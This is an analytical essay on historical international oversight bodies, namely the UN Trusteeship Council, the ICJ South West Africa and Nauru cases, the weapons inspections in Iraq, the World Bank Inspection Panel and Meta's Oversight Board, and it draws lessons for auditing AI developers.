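On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, and fallout reached people on the atolls of Rongelap and Utirik. On April 20, leaders of the Marshallese Congress and 100 other citizens sent a complaint to the UN (*Petition from the Marshallese People*, United States Mission to the United Nations, 1954). The petitioners called American rule "by far the most agreeable one in our memory", and several of them worked for the administration, including a district judge and the superintendent of schools.

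The petitioners asked for the tests to stop at once. If that was impossible, they wanted the United States to move people and valuables to safety before each explosion, teach the inhabitants how to protect themselves, train local medical staff and set aside money for lost land and houses. They wrote that the people of Rongelap would have avoided much of the danger if they had known not to drink the water after radioactive dust settled on the island.

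The Secretary-General sent the American government a copy on May 5, fifteen days after the date on the petition. The Council took up the matter in July. It questioned the territory's High Commissioner, Frank Midkiff, and heard Dwight Heine, the schools superintendent, speak for the islanders. Discovery and reporting had therefore worked fairly well.

The Council considered three draft resolutions. A British minister told Parliament that the Soviet Union wanted the tests to end and that India wanted a pause until the International Court of Justice had advised on whether they were legal (Hansard, 1954). The third draft, from Belgium, France and Britain, accepted further tests and asked for precautions. According to Gerig's record for the American government, *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*, the Council rejected the main paragraphs of India's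 draft by seven votes to two, with three abstentions, and adopted the three-power draft by nine to three.

All six administering states, including the United States, voted against India's proposal, as did China. It would have failed seven to five even if every abstainer had supported it. The Council had equal numbers of administering and non-administering states, but it was not balanced, because the administering states had a common interest and needed only one ally.

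The tests went on until 1958. In March 1956 the Marshallese Congress Hold-Over Committee's *Re-iteration of the Marshallese People's Petition to the United Nations* (1956) repeated the petitioners' request to a visiting mission, because the United States had announced another series. The State Department had described the islanders' injuries as temporary. More than two decades later, the UN Trusteeship Council's *Communication from the Marshall Islands Nitijela* (1980) circulated a resolution in which the islands' legislature was still giving the United States formal notice that it was liable for the damage to Bikini and its people. In 1986 the United States agreed to a fund of $150 million in full settlement of all claims, which many islanders consider far too little.

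Most petitions received less attention than this one. Early in 1960 the Council had 393 complaints about specific grievances on its agenda and passed resolutions on three. It dropped 95 because the French Cameroons had become independent, and it did not examine the other 295 because the governments concerned had sent no representatives to the session. It cleared several hundred at its next session. The Soviet delegate complained in 1961 that the examination of petitions had become "a mere formality", since the Council often just referred petitioners to the government's own comments.

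### South Africa refuses, and the Court advises

From 1946 South Africa insisted that its mandate had ended with the League and that it did not have to conclude a trusteeship agreement, as *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023) recounts. The Charter gave some support to the second claim, since it applied trusteeship to such mandated territories "as may be placed thereunder" by agreement.

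In December 1949 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about the legal status of South West Africa. *South-West Africa Cases; Advisory Opinion Concerning the International Status* (1950) held unanimously that the territory was still under the mandate, and by 12 votes to 2 that South Africa still had to submit reports and forward petitions, now to the UN. South Africa's right to govern came from the mandate, so it could not keep that right and discard the duties. However, the Court found by 8 votes to 6 that South Africa had no legal duty to place the territory under trusteeship. The Assembly accepted the opinion, but South Africa did not, and advisory opinions are not binding.

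The judges had added that UN supervision should not be stricter than the League's, which led to two more requests for opinions. The International Court of Justice's *Voting Procedure on Questions relating to Reports and Petitions* (1955) addressed whether the Assembly could decide on South West Africa by a two-thirds majority, when the League Council had needed unanimity. The judges agreed that it could, because the limit applied to the substance of supervision and the Assembly had to vote by its own rules. In December 1955 the Assembly asked whether one of its committees could hear petitioners in person. The judges said yes in June 1956, by 8 votes to 5, because the League Council had been free to allow hearings.

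The UN therefore had a clear right to supervise, a workable voting rule and witnesses who testified in person. South Africa still sent no reports, and it extended apartheid, its system of racial segregation and white rule, in the territory.

### Why Ethiopia and Liberia lost in 1966

A binding judgment required a lawsuit, and the inhabitants of South West Africa could not sue because only states can be parties to a case before the Court. But the mandate let other League members take "any dispute whatever" about its provisions to the League's court, whose role the Court had taken over. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued on November 4, 1960. They argued, among other things, that apartheid violated South Africa's duty to promote the inhabitants' well-being.

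In 1962 the International Court of Justice decided by 8 votes to 7 that it had jurisdiction to hear the case. On July 18, 1966, the judges split 7 to 7, and the president, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, used his casting vote to dismiss it. According to the court's *South-West Africa Cases (Second Phase)* (1966), they found that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in the subject of their claims, which lawyers usually call a lack of standing. They did not decide whether the mandate still existed or whether South Africa had broken it.

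The majority divided each mandate into two kinds of provision. The "special interests" provisions gave rights to individual League members or their citizens, such as the right of missionaries from any member state to enter and work in South West Africa. Ethiopia could therefore have sued if South Africa had barred Ethiopian missionaries. The "conduct" provisions set out how the governing power had to treat the inhabitants. The majority held that South Africa owed these duties to the League as an organization, not to individual members, so Ethiopia could not sue over apartheid.

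Several arguments supported this reading. The Covenant entrusted the territories to governing powers "on behalf of the League", and members took part in supervision only through the League's organs. Changes to a mandate needed the League Council's consent but not that of each member. A governing power that had to satisfy 40 or 50 states, each with its own opinion, would have been in an impossible position. And a clause that defines which disputes a court may hear does not by itself give anyone the legal right needed to win one.

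Ethiopia and Liberia replied that the League Council could not force its views on a governing power, so the sacred trust needed a court as its last safeguard. The majority answered that this argument amounted to claiming an *actio popularis*, a right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest, which international law did not then recognize. The judges in the majority accepted that their reasoning might leave nobody entitled to demand that South Africa perform its duties, but they said a court could not invent a right to avoid that result.

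The distinction between jurisdiction and standing seems strained here, although it is a respectable one. The clause covered disputes about the mandate's provisions in general, but the majority's reading made it useless for the provisions that mattered most to the inhabitants. The American judge, Philip Jessup, wrote in dissent that the judgment had no foundation in law. The International Commission of Jurists' *Judgment of the International Court of Justice on South West Africa (1966)* (1966), a study by a lawyers' human rights organization, noted criticism from around the world. The Court has since become more generous about standing. In 2022 it allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, although the alleged victims were not Gambians, because every party to that treaty has an interest in compliance with it.

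### The 1971 opinion and independence

The General Assembly reacted within months. On October 27, 1966, it declared the mandate at an end and made the territory the UN's direct responsibility. South Africa stayed, and in 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal and asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences followed for other states. The Court addressed that question in *Legal consequences for States of the continued presence of South Africa* (1971).

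The judges advised by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to withdraw immediately, and by 11 to 4 that UN members must not recognize its rule as lawful or do anything to support it. They made an exception for acts such as the registration of births and marriages, because the inhabitants would have suffered if other countries had ignored these. Nobody could make South Africa leave, so the opinion in effect put duties on the other countries that dealt with it.

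South Africa rejected this opinion as well and stayed for almost two more decades, fighting a war against the independence movement SWAPO. In 1978 the Security Council approved a plan for elections under UN supervision. South Africa carried it out only after a settlement in 1988 that also provided for Cuban troops to leave neighboring Angola. Namibia became independent on March 21, 1990. The rulings denied South Africa any legal title to the territory and helped to isolate the country, but the war, its cost and the 1988 settlement probably did more to end South African rule.

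### Nauru sues its former trustee

Nauru is a small Pacific island that Australia governed on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand, first under the League of Nations and then under the UN. The three countries mined its phosphate for fertilizer, and by the time the Nauruans took over the industry in 1967, about a third of the island had been stripped to rock. In 1989, 21 years after independence, Nauru sued Australia for the cost of restoring that land.

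Unlike Ethiopia, Nauru was complaining about duties owed to its own people. It was now a state, and both it and Australia had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Australia objected that the UN had already ended the trusteeship and that Britain and New Zealand were not parties to the case. In 1992 the judges rejected these objections and let the main claim proceed. The two governments settled in August 1993, before the Court ruled on whether Australia had broken its duties. Australia agreed to pay 107 million Australian dollars, 50 million of it over 20 years, and Britain and New Zealand later contributed 12 million each.

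The case shows that a beneficiary with standing can get some redress even from a reluctant trustee. But the redress came more than two decades after the mining at issue, and most of the mined land remains unrestored.

### Proposals to revive the Council for AI

In 2021, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, invited states to turn the idle Council into a forum that would act on behalf of future generations. It would also advise on global public risks and the "global commons", areas such as the high seas and the atmosphere that no country owns. One World Trust, a British charity, and other groups have made similar proposals.

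In *The Opportunity in the Storm* (2025), Ramu Damodaran, who represents the University for Peace at the UN, applied the idea to AI. He doubts that an agency made up only of governments would be enough, as it was for atomic energy, because companies control so much of AI. The Council he proposes would concentrate on action rather than debate, and would receive evidence from academic networks as governments receive climate reports. It would expect every country to follow agreed measures, including regulation at home, and would work with lenders to help countries that could not afford them. It would also act as a trustee for the future.

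He leaves out the powers that made the original Council useful. His list would not let the Council visit AI developers, send them compulsory questionnaires or take complaints from their staff, and he does not say who could go to court if a company or country refused to cooperate. A Council revived on these lines would not audit developers, though it would coordinate policy, which may well be worth doing.

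The proposal's legal basis is also doubtful. An earlier version, SDG Action's *A new trustee for the global commons*, relies on the word "areas" in Article 85, which it takes to cover more than territories. This reading is ingenious but weak, because the article refers to areas under trusteeship agreements, and the Charter allows such agreements only for territories. The Parliament of the World's Religions' *Repurposing the Trusteeship Council* more plausibly calls for a Charter amendment. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so the United States, Russia or China could block it alone.

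The United States seems unlikely to consent. In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, as reported in The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks as systems grow*. On November 24 Guterres called for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted countries to build on two newer UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, neither of which required a Charter amendment.

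### Who could take an AI developer to court

Visits and direct petitions would solve much of the access problem at an AI company. Visitors could speak to engineers whom management had not selected. The supervisor should choose the dates of its visits, since a company given notice could move a risky model or pause a training run. But neither visits nor petitions help much if the company refuses to cooperate.

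A law on AI audits should therefore name the people who can sue. Otherwise a court might conclude that a developer owes its safety duties only to the regulator, and nobody could enforce them if the regulator did nothing. The list should be short. The 1966 majority worried about 40 or 50 supervisors, and the same worry applies to a company with hundreds of millions of users. An auditor could sue for access that the law guarantees. A second public authority, such as a state attorney general, could sue if the regulator failed to act on a serious finding within a fixed time. People who had suffered harm could sue over their own losses.

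If a company ignores a court or moves abroad, a law modeled on the 1971 opinion could also forbid cloud providers, insurers and government buyers to support a system that a court had found unlawful. The law could make an exception for users such as hospitals that need time to replace the system.

Standing to sue would probably achieve more against an AI company than it could have against South Africa, because a national court can fine a company or seize its assets. But the timing of the court's intervention matters more. Nauru could claim the cost of repairs after the damage, but some harms from AI may be too large or permanent for compensation, so a court would need the power to stop a training run or release while it hears the case.

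## Weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

In November 1990, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, visited Iraq and accounted for all the material under their supervision (Hansard, 1990). Iraq was secretly trying to build a nuclear weapon at the time. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council sent inspectors who could enter any site without notice, whereas the Trusteeship Council's missions had to agree their dates with the governing power. The inspectors in Iraq also had the backing of the states that had just defeated the country.

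### What the IAEA had missed

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors went to the Tuwaitha nuclear research center twice a year. They checked two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, together occupying not much more than a quarter of the site, according to Thome (1992), a former IAEA official. Iraq did much of its secret work in other buildings there. A British minister told Parliament in November 1991 that the agency's reports had shown no significant diversion of supervised material, but that Iraq had still got around the safeguards (Hansard (1991)).

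The inspectors' narrow focus came partly from habit. In the early 1970s, negotiators rejected a South African proposal to restrict safeguards to declared material. But Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, describes a "cultural drift" in how the agency treated undeclared material and sites. An AI auditor with a broad written mandate could similarly drift into testing only the models the company lists.

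### What the new inspectors could do

Security Council Resolution 687, of April 3, 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had 15 days to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its missiles with a range over 150 kilometers, and then had to give them up under supervision. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

In an exchange of letters in May 1991, Iraq agreed that the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) could enter any site, copy any record, conduct interviews, take samples abroad for analysis, photograph from the air and install monitoring equipment (United Nations). Inspectors later lived in Baghdad and used cameras, sensors and helicopters to watch factories that could make weapons. By 1998 the monitoring center there had up to 100 staff.

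According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's investigation of the 2003 war, the Council expected that Iraq would disclose everything, UNSCOM would verify it, and the weapons would then be eliminated. Many people thought this would take about a year. Iraq's first declaration listed some chemical weapons and 53 missiles, and denied any biological weapons program (United Nations). In June, Iraqi guards kept inspectors out at the front gate of a military camp while a convoy carrying uranium enrichment equipment left by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots (FAS, the Federation of American Scientists).

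### How inspectors exposed false declarations

Inspectors took four years to expose Iraq's biological weapons program. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, explains why in its *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). Iraq had presented Al Hakam, its main biological weapons factory, as a civilian plant for products such as vaccines. Inspectors who went there in September 1991 noticed air defenses, bunkers, an isolated location and a weak business case, but their samples tested negative at the one laboratory that analyzed them. They also assumed that nobody would produce dangerous germs in a building with such poor containment, when in fact Iraq had accepted more risk than foreign experts thought reasonable.

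UNSCOM inspectors compared Iraq's imports of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, with the uses Iraq could account for. In July 1995, under pressure from this and other evidence, Iraq admitted making biological agents in bulk at Al Hakam. The next month Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq then revealed a large hidden archive and admitted using two more production sites and filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents.

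Foreign intelligence helped little in this case. Governments had given UNSCOM's inspectors the names of suspected biological sites, but none of those they visited had been part of the program, and Al Hakam was not among them. Ordinary office papers were more useful. In 1992 inspectors saw a diagram on a director's wall that included weapons facilities among his company's projects, and in 1995 they found a telephone directory that helped them work out which establishments belonged to the military industries. Iraq coached the people they interviewed, but contradictions between the answers showed inspectors where to look next.

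| Program | What Iraq first declared | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | No weapons program | Bulk production, with agents in 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs |
| VX, a nerve agent | Laboratory research only | Production of 3.9 tons |
| Long-range missiles | 48 operational missiles | 85 more that Iraq had kept back |
| Nuclear | Material the IAEA already supervised | Secretly acquired material and equipment to enrich uranium |

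The missile figures come from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), the nuclear details from FAS and the rest from UNMOVIC.

By March 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and all of Al Hakam, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM Main Achievements* (1998). It spent $25–30 million a year in cash and received help from governments worth about twice that, which seems cheap for the result. Inspectors sometimes destroyed things before they understood them. In October 1991 a chemical team oversaw the destruction of dozens of empty bombs without realizing that their black stripes and unusual lining marked them as biological weapons.

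### Inspectors on loan from governments

UNSCOM started without a regular budget, so it borrowed staff from governments, which usually kept paying their salaries. In 1998, governments had supplied more than 40 of the roughly 60 staff in its New York office. UNSCOM got excellent specialists this way, especially in the early years, and only a few countries had anyone with experience of making the weapons it was looking for. But an inspector who depends on a defense ministry for a salary and a next job has a reason to keep that ministry informed.

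UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* acknowledges a "strong perception" that UNSCOM was under American and, to a lesser degree, British influence. Iraq accused the inspectors of collecting intelligence that its enemies could use, and for a time it banned American inspectors. Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq's complaint therefore had some basis, though Iraq had weapons programs to hide and would have complained anyway.

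UNSCOM relied on governments' laboratories too. It sometimes had only one laboratory analyze a sample, and it gave Iraq no portion to test. When Iraq disputed a result, neither side could easily settle the matter.

In the autumn of 1998 Iraq halted the monitoring. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and its inspectors never returned. The threat of force had helped inspectors get into many sites, but after the two governments carried it out, nobody inspected UNSCOM's sites for almost four years. UNMOVIC found that Iraq worked on banned missiles during that gap, whereas monitoring had stopped similar projects in the early 1990s.

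### How UNMOVIC differed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose design addressed most of these complaints. UNMOVIC hired nearly all its staff on UN contracts, trained them before they went to Iraq and bought most of its own equipment. Only the chairman and one office could receive intelligence from governments, and they could send nothing back. The rules required that at least two laboratories analyze each sample and that Iraq receive a portion.

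From 1996, the UN supervised Iraq's oil sales and set aside 0.8% of the revenue for inspections, so Iraq paid for its inspectors but could not choose them or negotiate their fee. An industry levy would likewise make AI developers pay for their auditors without letting them choose the auditors or negotiate the fee.

The new design had drawbacks. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that the emphasis had moved from controlling Iraq to supervising the commission's own chairman. UNMOVIC also separated its analysts from its inspectors, and the two divisions then competed for the same few experienced people.

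Iraq did not admit the inspectors until November 2002. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The inspectors left on March 18, 2003, and submitted their plans for the remaining work to the Security Council the next day, just before the American-led invasion began. UNMOVIC was more independent than UNSCOM, but this made no difference to governments that were ready to act without its findings.

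### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

Nobody found the stockpiles that the invading governments had expected. UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq had declared the vast majority of the chemical weapons it still had after the Gulf War, and that UN inspectors had supervised their destruction, mostly by 1994. The stock Iraq secretly destroyed in 1991 was mainly undeclared and appears to have included all its bulk biological agents. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq on behalf of the United States after the invasion, reached similar conclusions about the biological agents.

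Yet UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), published in the month of the invasion, still listed about 100 open questions in 29 groups. Iraq said it had destroyed many of the records along with the weapons, so inspectors could not tell which weapons it had destroyed and which it might have hidden. In February 2003 Iraq dug up a firing range to show what had happened to the 157 biological bombs. The inspectors could account for 128. The other 29 may well have been buried nearby, but the inspectors left before anyone found them.

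A little probability shows the difficulty. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has a hidden stockpile, and inspectors would find any such stockpile 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that one exists is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

A search that would succeed 95% of the time lowers the probability to 5%, and only a perfect search would lower it to zero. The starting suspicion matters at least as much. An observer who began at 90%, as many people might after Iraq's earlier lies, would still be at 64% after the first search and would call the inspections a failure. An observer who began at 50% would find them fairly reassuring.

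South Africa had also dismantled its seven nuclear devices in secret, as SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, recounts. But it voluntarily disclosed this in 1993 and invited inspectors, who accepted its account. A country that destroys its weapons in secret can still be trusted, though it helps if it has not spent years deceiving inspectors.

If an AI company deleted a dangerous model and its training logs, its auditor, like the inspectors in Iraq, would lack the records needed to verify the destruction. The company should have to keep the logs and let the auditor witness the deletion. Brundage and colleagues would draw an adverse inference from withheld evidence. That is sensible when deciding whether to trust a company, but in Iraq the inference that missing records meant hidden weapons was wrong. A regulator should therefore use such an inference to justify a further search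 or a temporary halt, but be slower to treat it as proof.

### The Additional Protocol

The most lasting reform was to ordinary nuclear safeguards. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to the agreements under which states declare their nuclear material. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a state that accepts it also reports on nuclear research, waste and trade in listed equipment, and gives inspectors access to suspected as well as declared sites. The IAEA compares what it learns with public sources and information from other states. Its inspectors used to check mainly whether a declaration was correct, and they now also check whether it is complete.

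The IAEA has claimed that with such powers it would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is plausible, since its inspectors already visited the site twice a year, but the agency is judging its own reform.

The second question is much harder to answer. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use for 75 of them, but for 61 others it could conclude this only about declared material.

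States can also refuse the protocol or stop applying it. Iran applied it from January 2016 and suspended it in February 2021, after almost three years of renewed American sanctions. The United States accepted a version with a national security exemption that lets it decide for itself when and where to restrict what inspectors see (Nuclear Threat Initiative [NTI], 2021).

### Could an international agency inspect AI?

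In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI systems would eventually need something like the IAEA, and António Guterres said he favored the idea. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) argued that no existing institution could simply be copied. Safety expertise and computing power were concentrated in a few companies, mostly American, and the UN had little technical capacity. They wanted the UN to build agreement on norms instead of running technical inspections.

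UNSCOM started with about a dozen people and no established procedures, but it had a team in Iraq within two months because it borrowed experts from interested governments. An AI inspectorate could easily lose its independence as UNSCOM did, because many of the people it would need work for the developers.

Hausenloy and Dennis also stress that trained models are easy to copy, which is a more serious problem. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. But model weights are a file, so a company could show inspectors that it had deleted one copy and keep another on a portable drive.

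Biological weapons are a closer comparison to AI than nuclear weapons are. A single vial of bacteria can grow into a large stock, and UNMOVIC considered it virtually impossible to account for every vial in Iraq. Growth media were easier to count. AI auditors could similarly count computing hardware, because chips can't be copied like files, few companies make the most advanced ones, and a large data center needs a power supply that is difficult to hide.

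A hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days over 90 days. If its declared training runs used 6 million and its customers used 2 million, inspectors would ask about the remaining million, enough to keep about 11,000 chips busy for the whole period. The developer might have lost that time to repairs and idle chips, or used it on a model it hadn't declared.

This method would be best at finding large undeclared training runs. It would probably miss a stolen model, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Hausenloy and Dennis warn that computing power may become a poorer guide to a model's abilities as algorithms improve. Inspectors also cannot tell what chips computed by counting them, so they would need reliable hardware logs, as in the highest assurance level of Brundage and colleagues.

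The political obstacle is larger than the technical one. UNMOVIC thought its powers were unlikely to be a model for other inspections, because they followed a military defeat. No such defeat will force the United States to open its data centers, and it can veto any Security Council resolution. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump took the same position at the General Assembly a year later. The UN's new 40-member scientific panel on AI is meant to provide advice, and the global dialogue is a forum for debate.

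An agreement among a few governments to check one another's largest data centers seems more attainable than a worldwide agency, though it too would depend on American consent. A single country could adopt part of the inspectors' method without a treaty. From 1996, both Iraq and the countries that exported to it had to report shipments of sensitive goods to the inspectors, who could compare the two accounts. A national regulator could likewise require chip makers and cloud providers to report their large sales, and compare these reports with what AI developers declare.

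## Complaint bodies at the World Bank and Meta

The World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have each set up a body to examine their own decisions. Both bodies depend mostly on complaints, whereas the UN inspectors in Iraq chose where to look. The World Bank Inspection Panel dates from 1993 and hears complaints from people who believe a Bank project has harmed them. Meta's Oversight Board began work in 2020 and hears appeals from users who think the company was wrong to remove a post or to leave one up.

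### The dam that led to the Inspection Panel

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada River and its canals. The reservoir would flood the land of at least 100,000 people, and a protest movement, the Narmada Bachao Andolan, campaigned against the dam in India and abroad. In 1991 the Bank commissioned an outside review led by Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme. Morse and his colleagues reported in 1992 that the Bank had not followed its own policies on resettlement and the environment, and advised it to step back from the project. The Bank's directors voted to continue with conditions, but in March 1993 India gave up the rest of the loan.

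The Morse review covered only one project, and people affected by the next dam would have had to campaign for years to get another review. In September 1993 the Bank's Executive Directors, who represent the member governments and act as its board, created a permanent Panel. Dustin Schäfer, who wrote his doctorate on the Panel, describes it as a political concession that the communities extracted from the Bank, in the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026).

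### Who may complain, and who investigates

Under rules that the World Bank (2025) adopted that March, the Panel has three members of different nationalities. The Bank's president nominates them and the directors appoint them for a single five-year term. Anyone who has worked for the World Bank Group must wait two years after leaving before joining the Panel, and former members can never work for the Group again. Only the directors can remove a member, and only for cause. Members therefore have no prospect of renewal or a later job at the Bank to protect. The weak point is the nomination, because the president heads the management that the Panel investigates.

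A complaint, which the Bank calls a request for inspection, must come from at least two people in the borrowing country or from their representative. They must argue that the Bank broke its own operational policies and that this has harmed them or probably will, and they must have raised the problem with management first. The Panel investigates only the Bank, so it cannot hear a complaint about something the borrowing government did on its own. It also cannot object to a harmful project if the Bank followed all its policies. Guidance notes do not count as policies, so the Bank could in principle stop the Panel from reviewing a practice by moving it from a policy to a guidance note.

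World Bank management has 21 business days to respond to a complaint. The Inspection Panel then has another 21 to decide whether the complaint is eligible and whether to recommend an investigation. If it recommends one, the Bank's directors may discuss only technical points of eligibility, not the merits, before they authorize it.

The complainants and the government can then try to settle through the Bank's Dispute Resolution Service. If they reach an agreement, the Panel closes the case without findings, and the parties may keep the terms secret. This may suit the complainants, who usually want a solution more than a finding, but the public does not learn what the Bank did wrong.

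If there is no settlement, the Panel investigates. Its members have access to all relevant staff and records at the Bank, but they need the government's consent to inspect anything in the country. They report to the directors and the president, and management has six weeks to propose an action plan. The Panel may comment on whether management properly consulted the affected people about the plan, but the directors may not ask it to assess the rest of the plan. Before publication, complainants can read the full report in a Bank office over two working days if they sign a confidentiality agreement and make no copies.

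### A complaint from Ruaha National Park

In 2017 the Bank approved $150 million in credit for REGROW, a project to develop tourism in southern Tanzania. Part of the project strengthened the agency whose rangers patrol Ruaha National Park. The government had expanded the park in 2008 onto land where people lived and grazed cattle.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 20, 2023 | Two residents complain to the Panel |
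| August 18, 2023 | Management denies any breach of policy |
| November 15, 2023 | The directors authorize an investigation |
| May 3, 2024 | The residents file a second complaint |
| June 27, 2024 | Management corrects its first response |
| September 16, 2024 | The Panel reports |
| November 6, 2024 | Tanzania cancels the project |
| April 1, 2025 | The directors approve an action plan |
| February 10, 2026 | Management reports every action complete |

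The two residents asked for confidentiality because they feared retaliation. According to the Inspection Panel (2024), they alleged that rangers had used excessive force and seized large numbers of cattle, that the government was about to evict whole villages, and that the Bank had failed to apply its policy on Indigenous peoples. Management replied that the Bank had complied with every policy. It regarded the cattle seizures as a matter of Tanzanian law and saw no connection between the project and the alleged killings.

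The Panel visited the area and recommended investigating the violence but not the evictions, because the government had not yet redrawn the park boundary and would decide on resettlement only afterward. The government issued the new boundary a month later. In their second complaint, the residents said that the new boundary left at least 23 villages inside the park and that more than 21,000 people faced eviction. The Panel added the evictions to its investigation. By then, the Bank had suspended payments because the government had started preparing for resettlement without the agreed safeguards.

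Management then changed its account before the Panel reported. After more thorough field visits, it accepted that it had underestimated the risks and that helping rangers enforce the law had made violent confrontations more likely. The investigation probably contributed to the change, since management knew the Panel was interviewing its staff, but the earlier suspension shows that management already had doubts of its own.

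According to the Inspection Panel's *Board Discusses Panel’s Investigation Report on Tanzania REGROW Project*, the Panel found that the Bank had broken its policies on resettlement, environmental assessment and project financing, and that these violations had contributed to the harm. Seven weeks after the report, Tanzania canceled the project, and the Bank lost its legal basis for holding the government to the resettlement policy. Management took more than five months to submit an action plan.

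The plan included a $2.8 million project to support livelihoods in 45 villages, a $100 million national program that would also cover communities around the park, a complaints hotline, and new guidance and training for Bank staff. It did not include compensation. The Oakland Institute, which advised the two residents, reports in *Accountability Now* (2025) that the communities rejected the plan. They wanted a return to the park's 1998 borders, reparations, and justice for victims of the rangers.

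The Inspection Panel's *Recommendation for Verification of the Implementation of the Management Action Plan* (2025) asked the directors to let two people spend three or four days in Tanzania to check what management had done. It cited a continuing risk of retaliation and reports that two villagers had died in April and May 2025.

Management judged its own work complete in the World Bank's *First Progress Report on the Implementation of Management's Action Plan* (2026), but the plan had only required the Bank to approve the $2.8 million project by February 2025. By late October the Bank had paid out 41% of the money, and an organization meant to offer legal information and counseling had not yet begun its field activities. The residents were still asking for compensation for the 2008 expansion and its effects, which management considered outside the Bank's responsibility.

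A complaint from two people led the Bank to admit serious failures within about a year. The action plan took nearly two years and left out what the complainants had asked for.

### Few complaints, and two reforms

By May 2026 the World Bank's Inspection Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, according to *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (Inter Press Service, 2026), by Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, two law professors who were involved in setting up the Panel. It has received about six complaints a year, and only a minority have led to a full investigation. In fiscal 2025 the Panel handled eight new complaints and registered six of them, according to its *Agility and Resilience During Change*. The Bank's management receives hundreds of complaints a year through its own complaints service.

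The small number may understate how often the Bank's projects hurt people, because borrowing governments do not have to tell people that the Panel exists, and many people do not know that the Bank is paying for the road or dam in question. These points come from the *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) of a two-member task force that the directors appointed in 2025 to advise on merging the Group's complaint bodies. The Task Force also found the Panel's entry rules more restrictive than those at comparable development banks. The Panel's members have defended the rules on the grounds that the Panel is a last resort and that easier access could flood it with cases. The Task Force disagreed, partly because management's service already handles so many. The Panel had 10 open cases, about 10 staff and a budget of $5.36 million in fiscal 2026, so it could probably take on somewhat more cases.

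The directors had already loosened the rules in September 2020. According to the Inspection Panel's *Quarterly eNewsletter* (2020), they created the Dispute Resolution Service, allowed complaints up to 15 months after a new project closes, and let the Panel verify some action plans with the directors' approval. The Panel needs that approval for each case, so it had to ask about Tanzania.

A larger change came in June 2026, when the World Bank (2026) announced that it would merge the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the Group's private-sector lending and insurance. One vice president will lead the new body and report to the boards, and the old bodies continue in the meantime. Bradlow and Hunter had argued for keeping a panel of three to judge compliance, because management would find it harder to pressure three people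 than one. The boards published the Task Force's final report only after they had approved the merger, and the detailed rules were still unwritten in July. Whether the Panel's independence survives will depend on those rules and on who is appointed vice president.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take money back out of the trust if it dislikes a decision, but the Board will eventually need more. Meta also appointed the trustees and chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other members. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees formally appoint them, which gives members some independence from Meta, though less than the World Bank's single term and lifetime employment ban provide.

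A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can appeal to the Oversight Board, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board selects cases that raise wider questions, and five members normally decide each one. Meta must carry out the decision on the post within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to within 60 days but may refuse.

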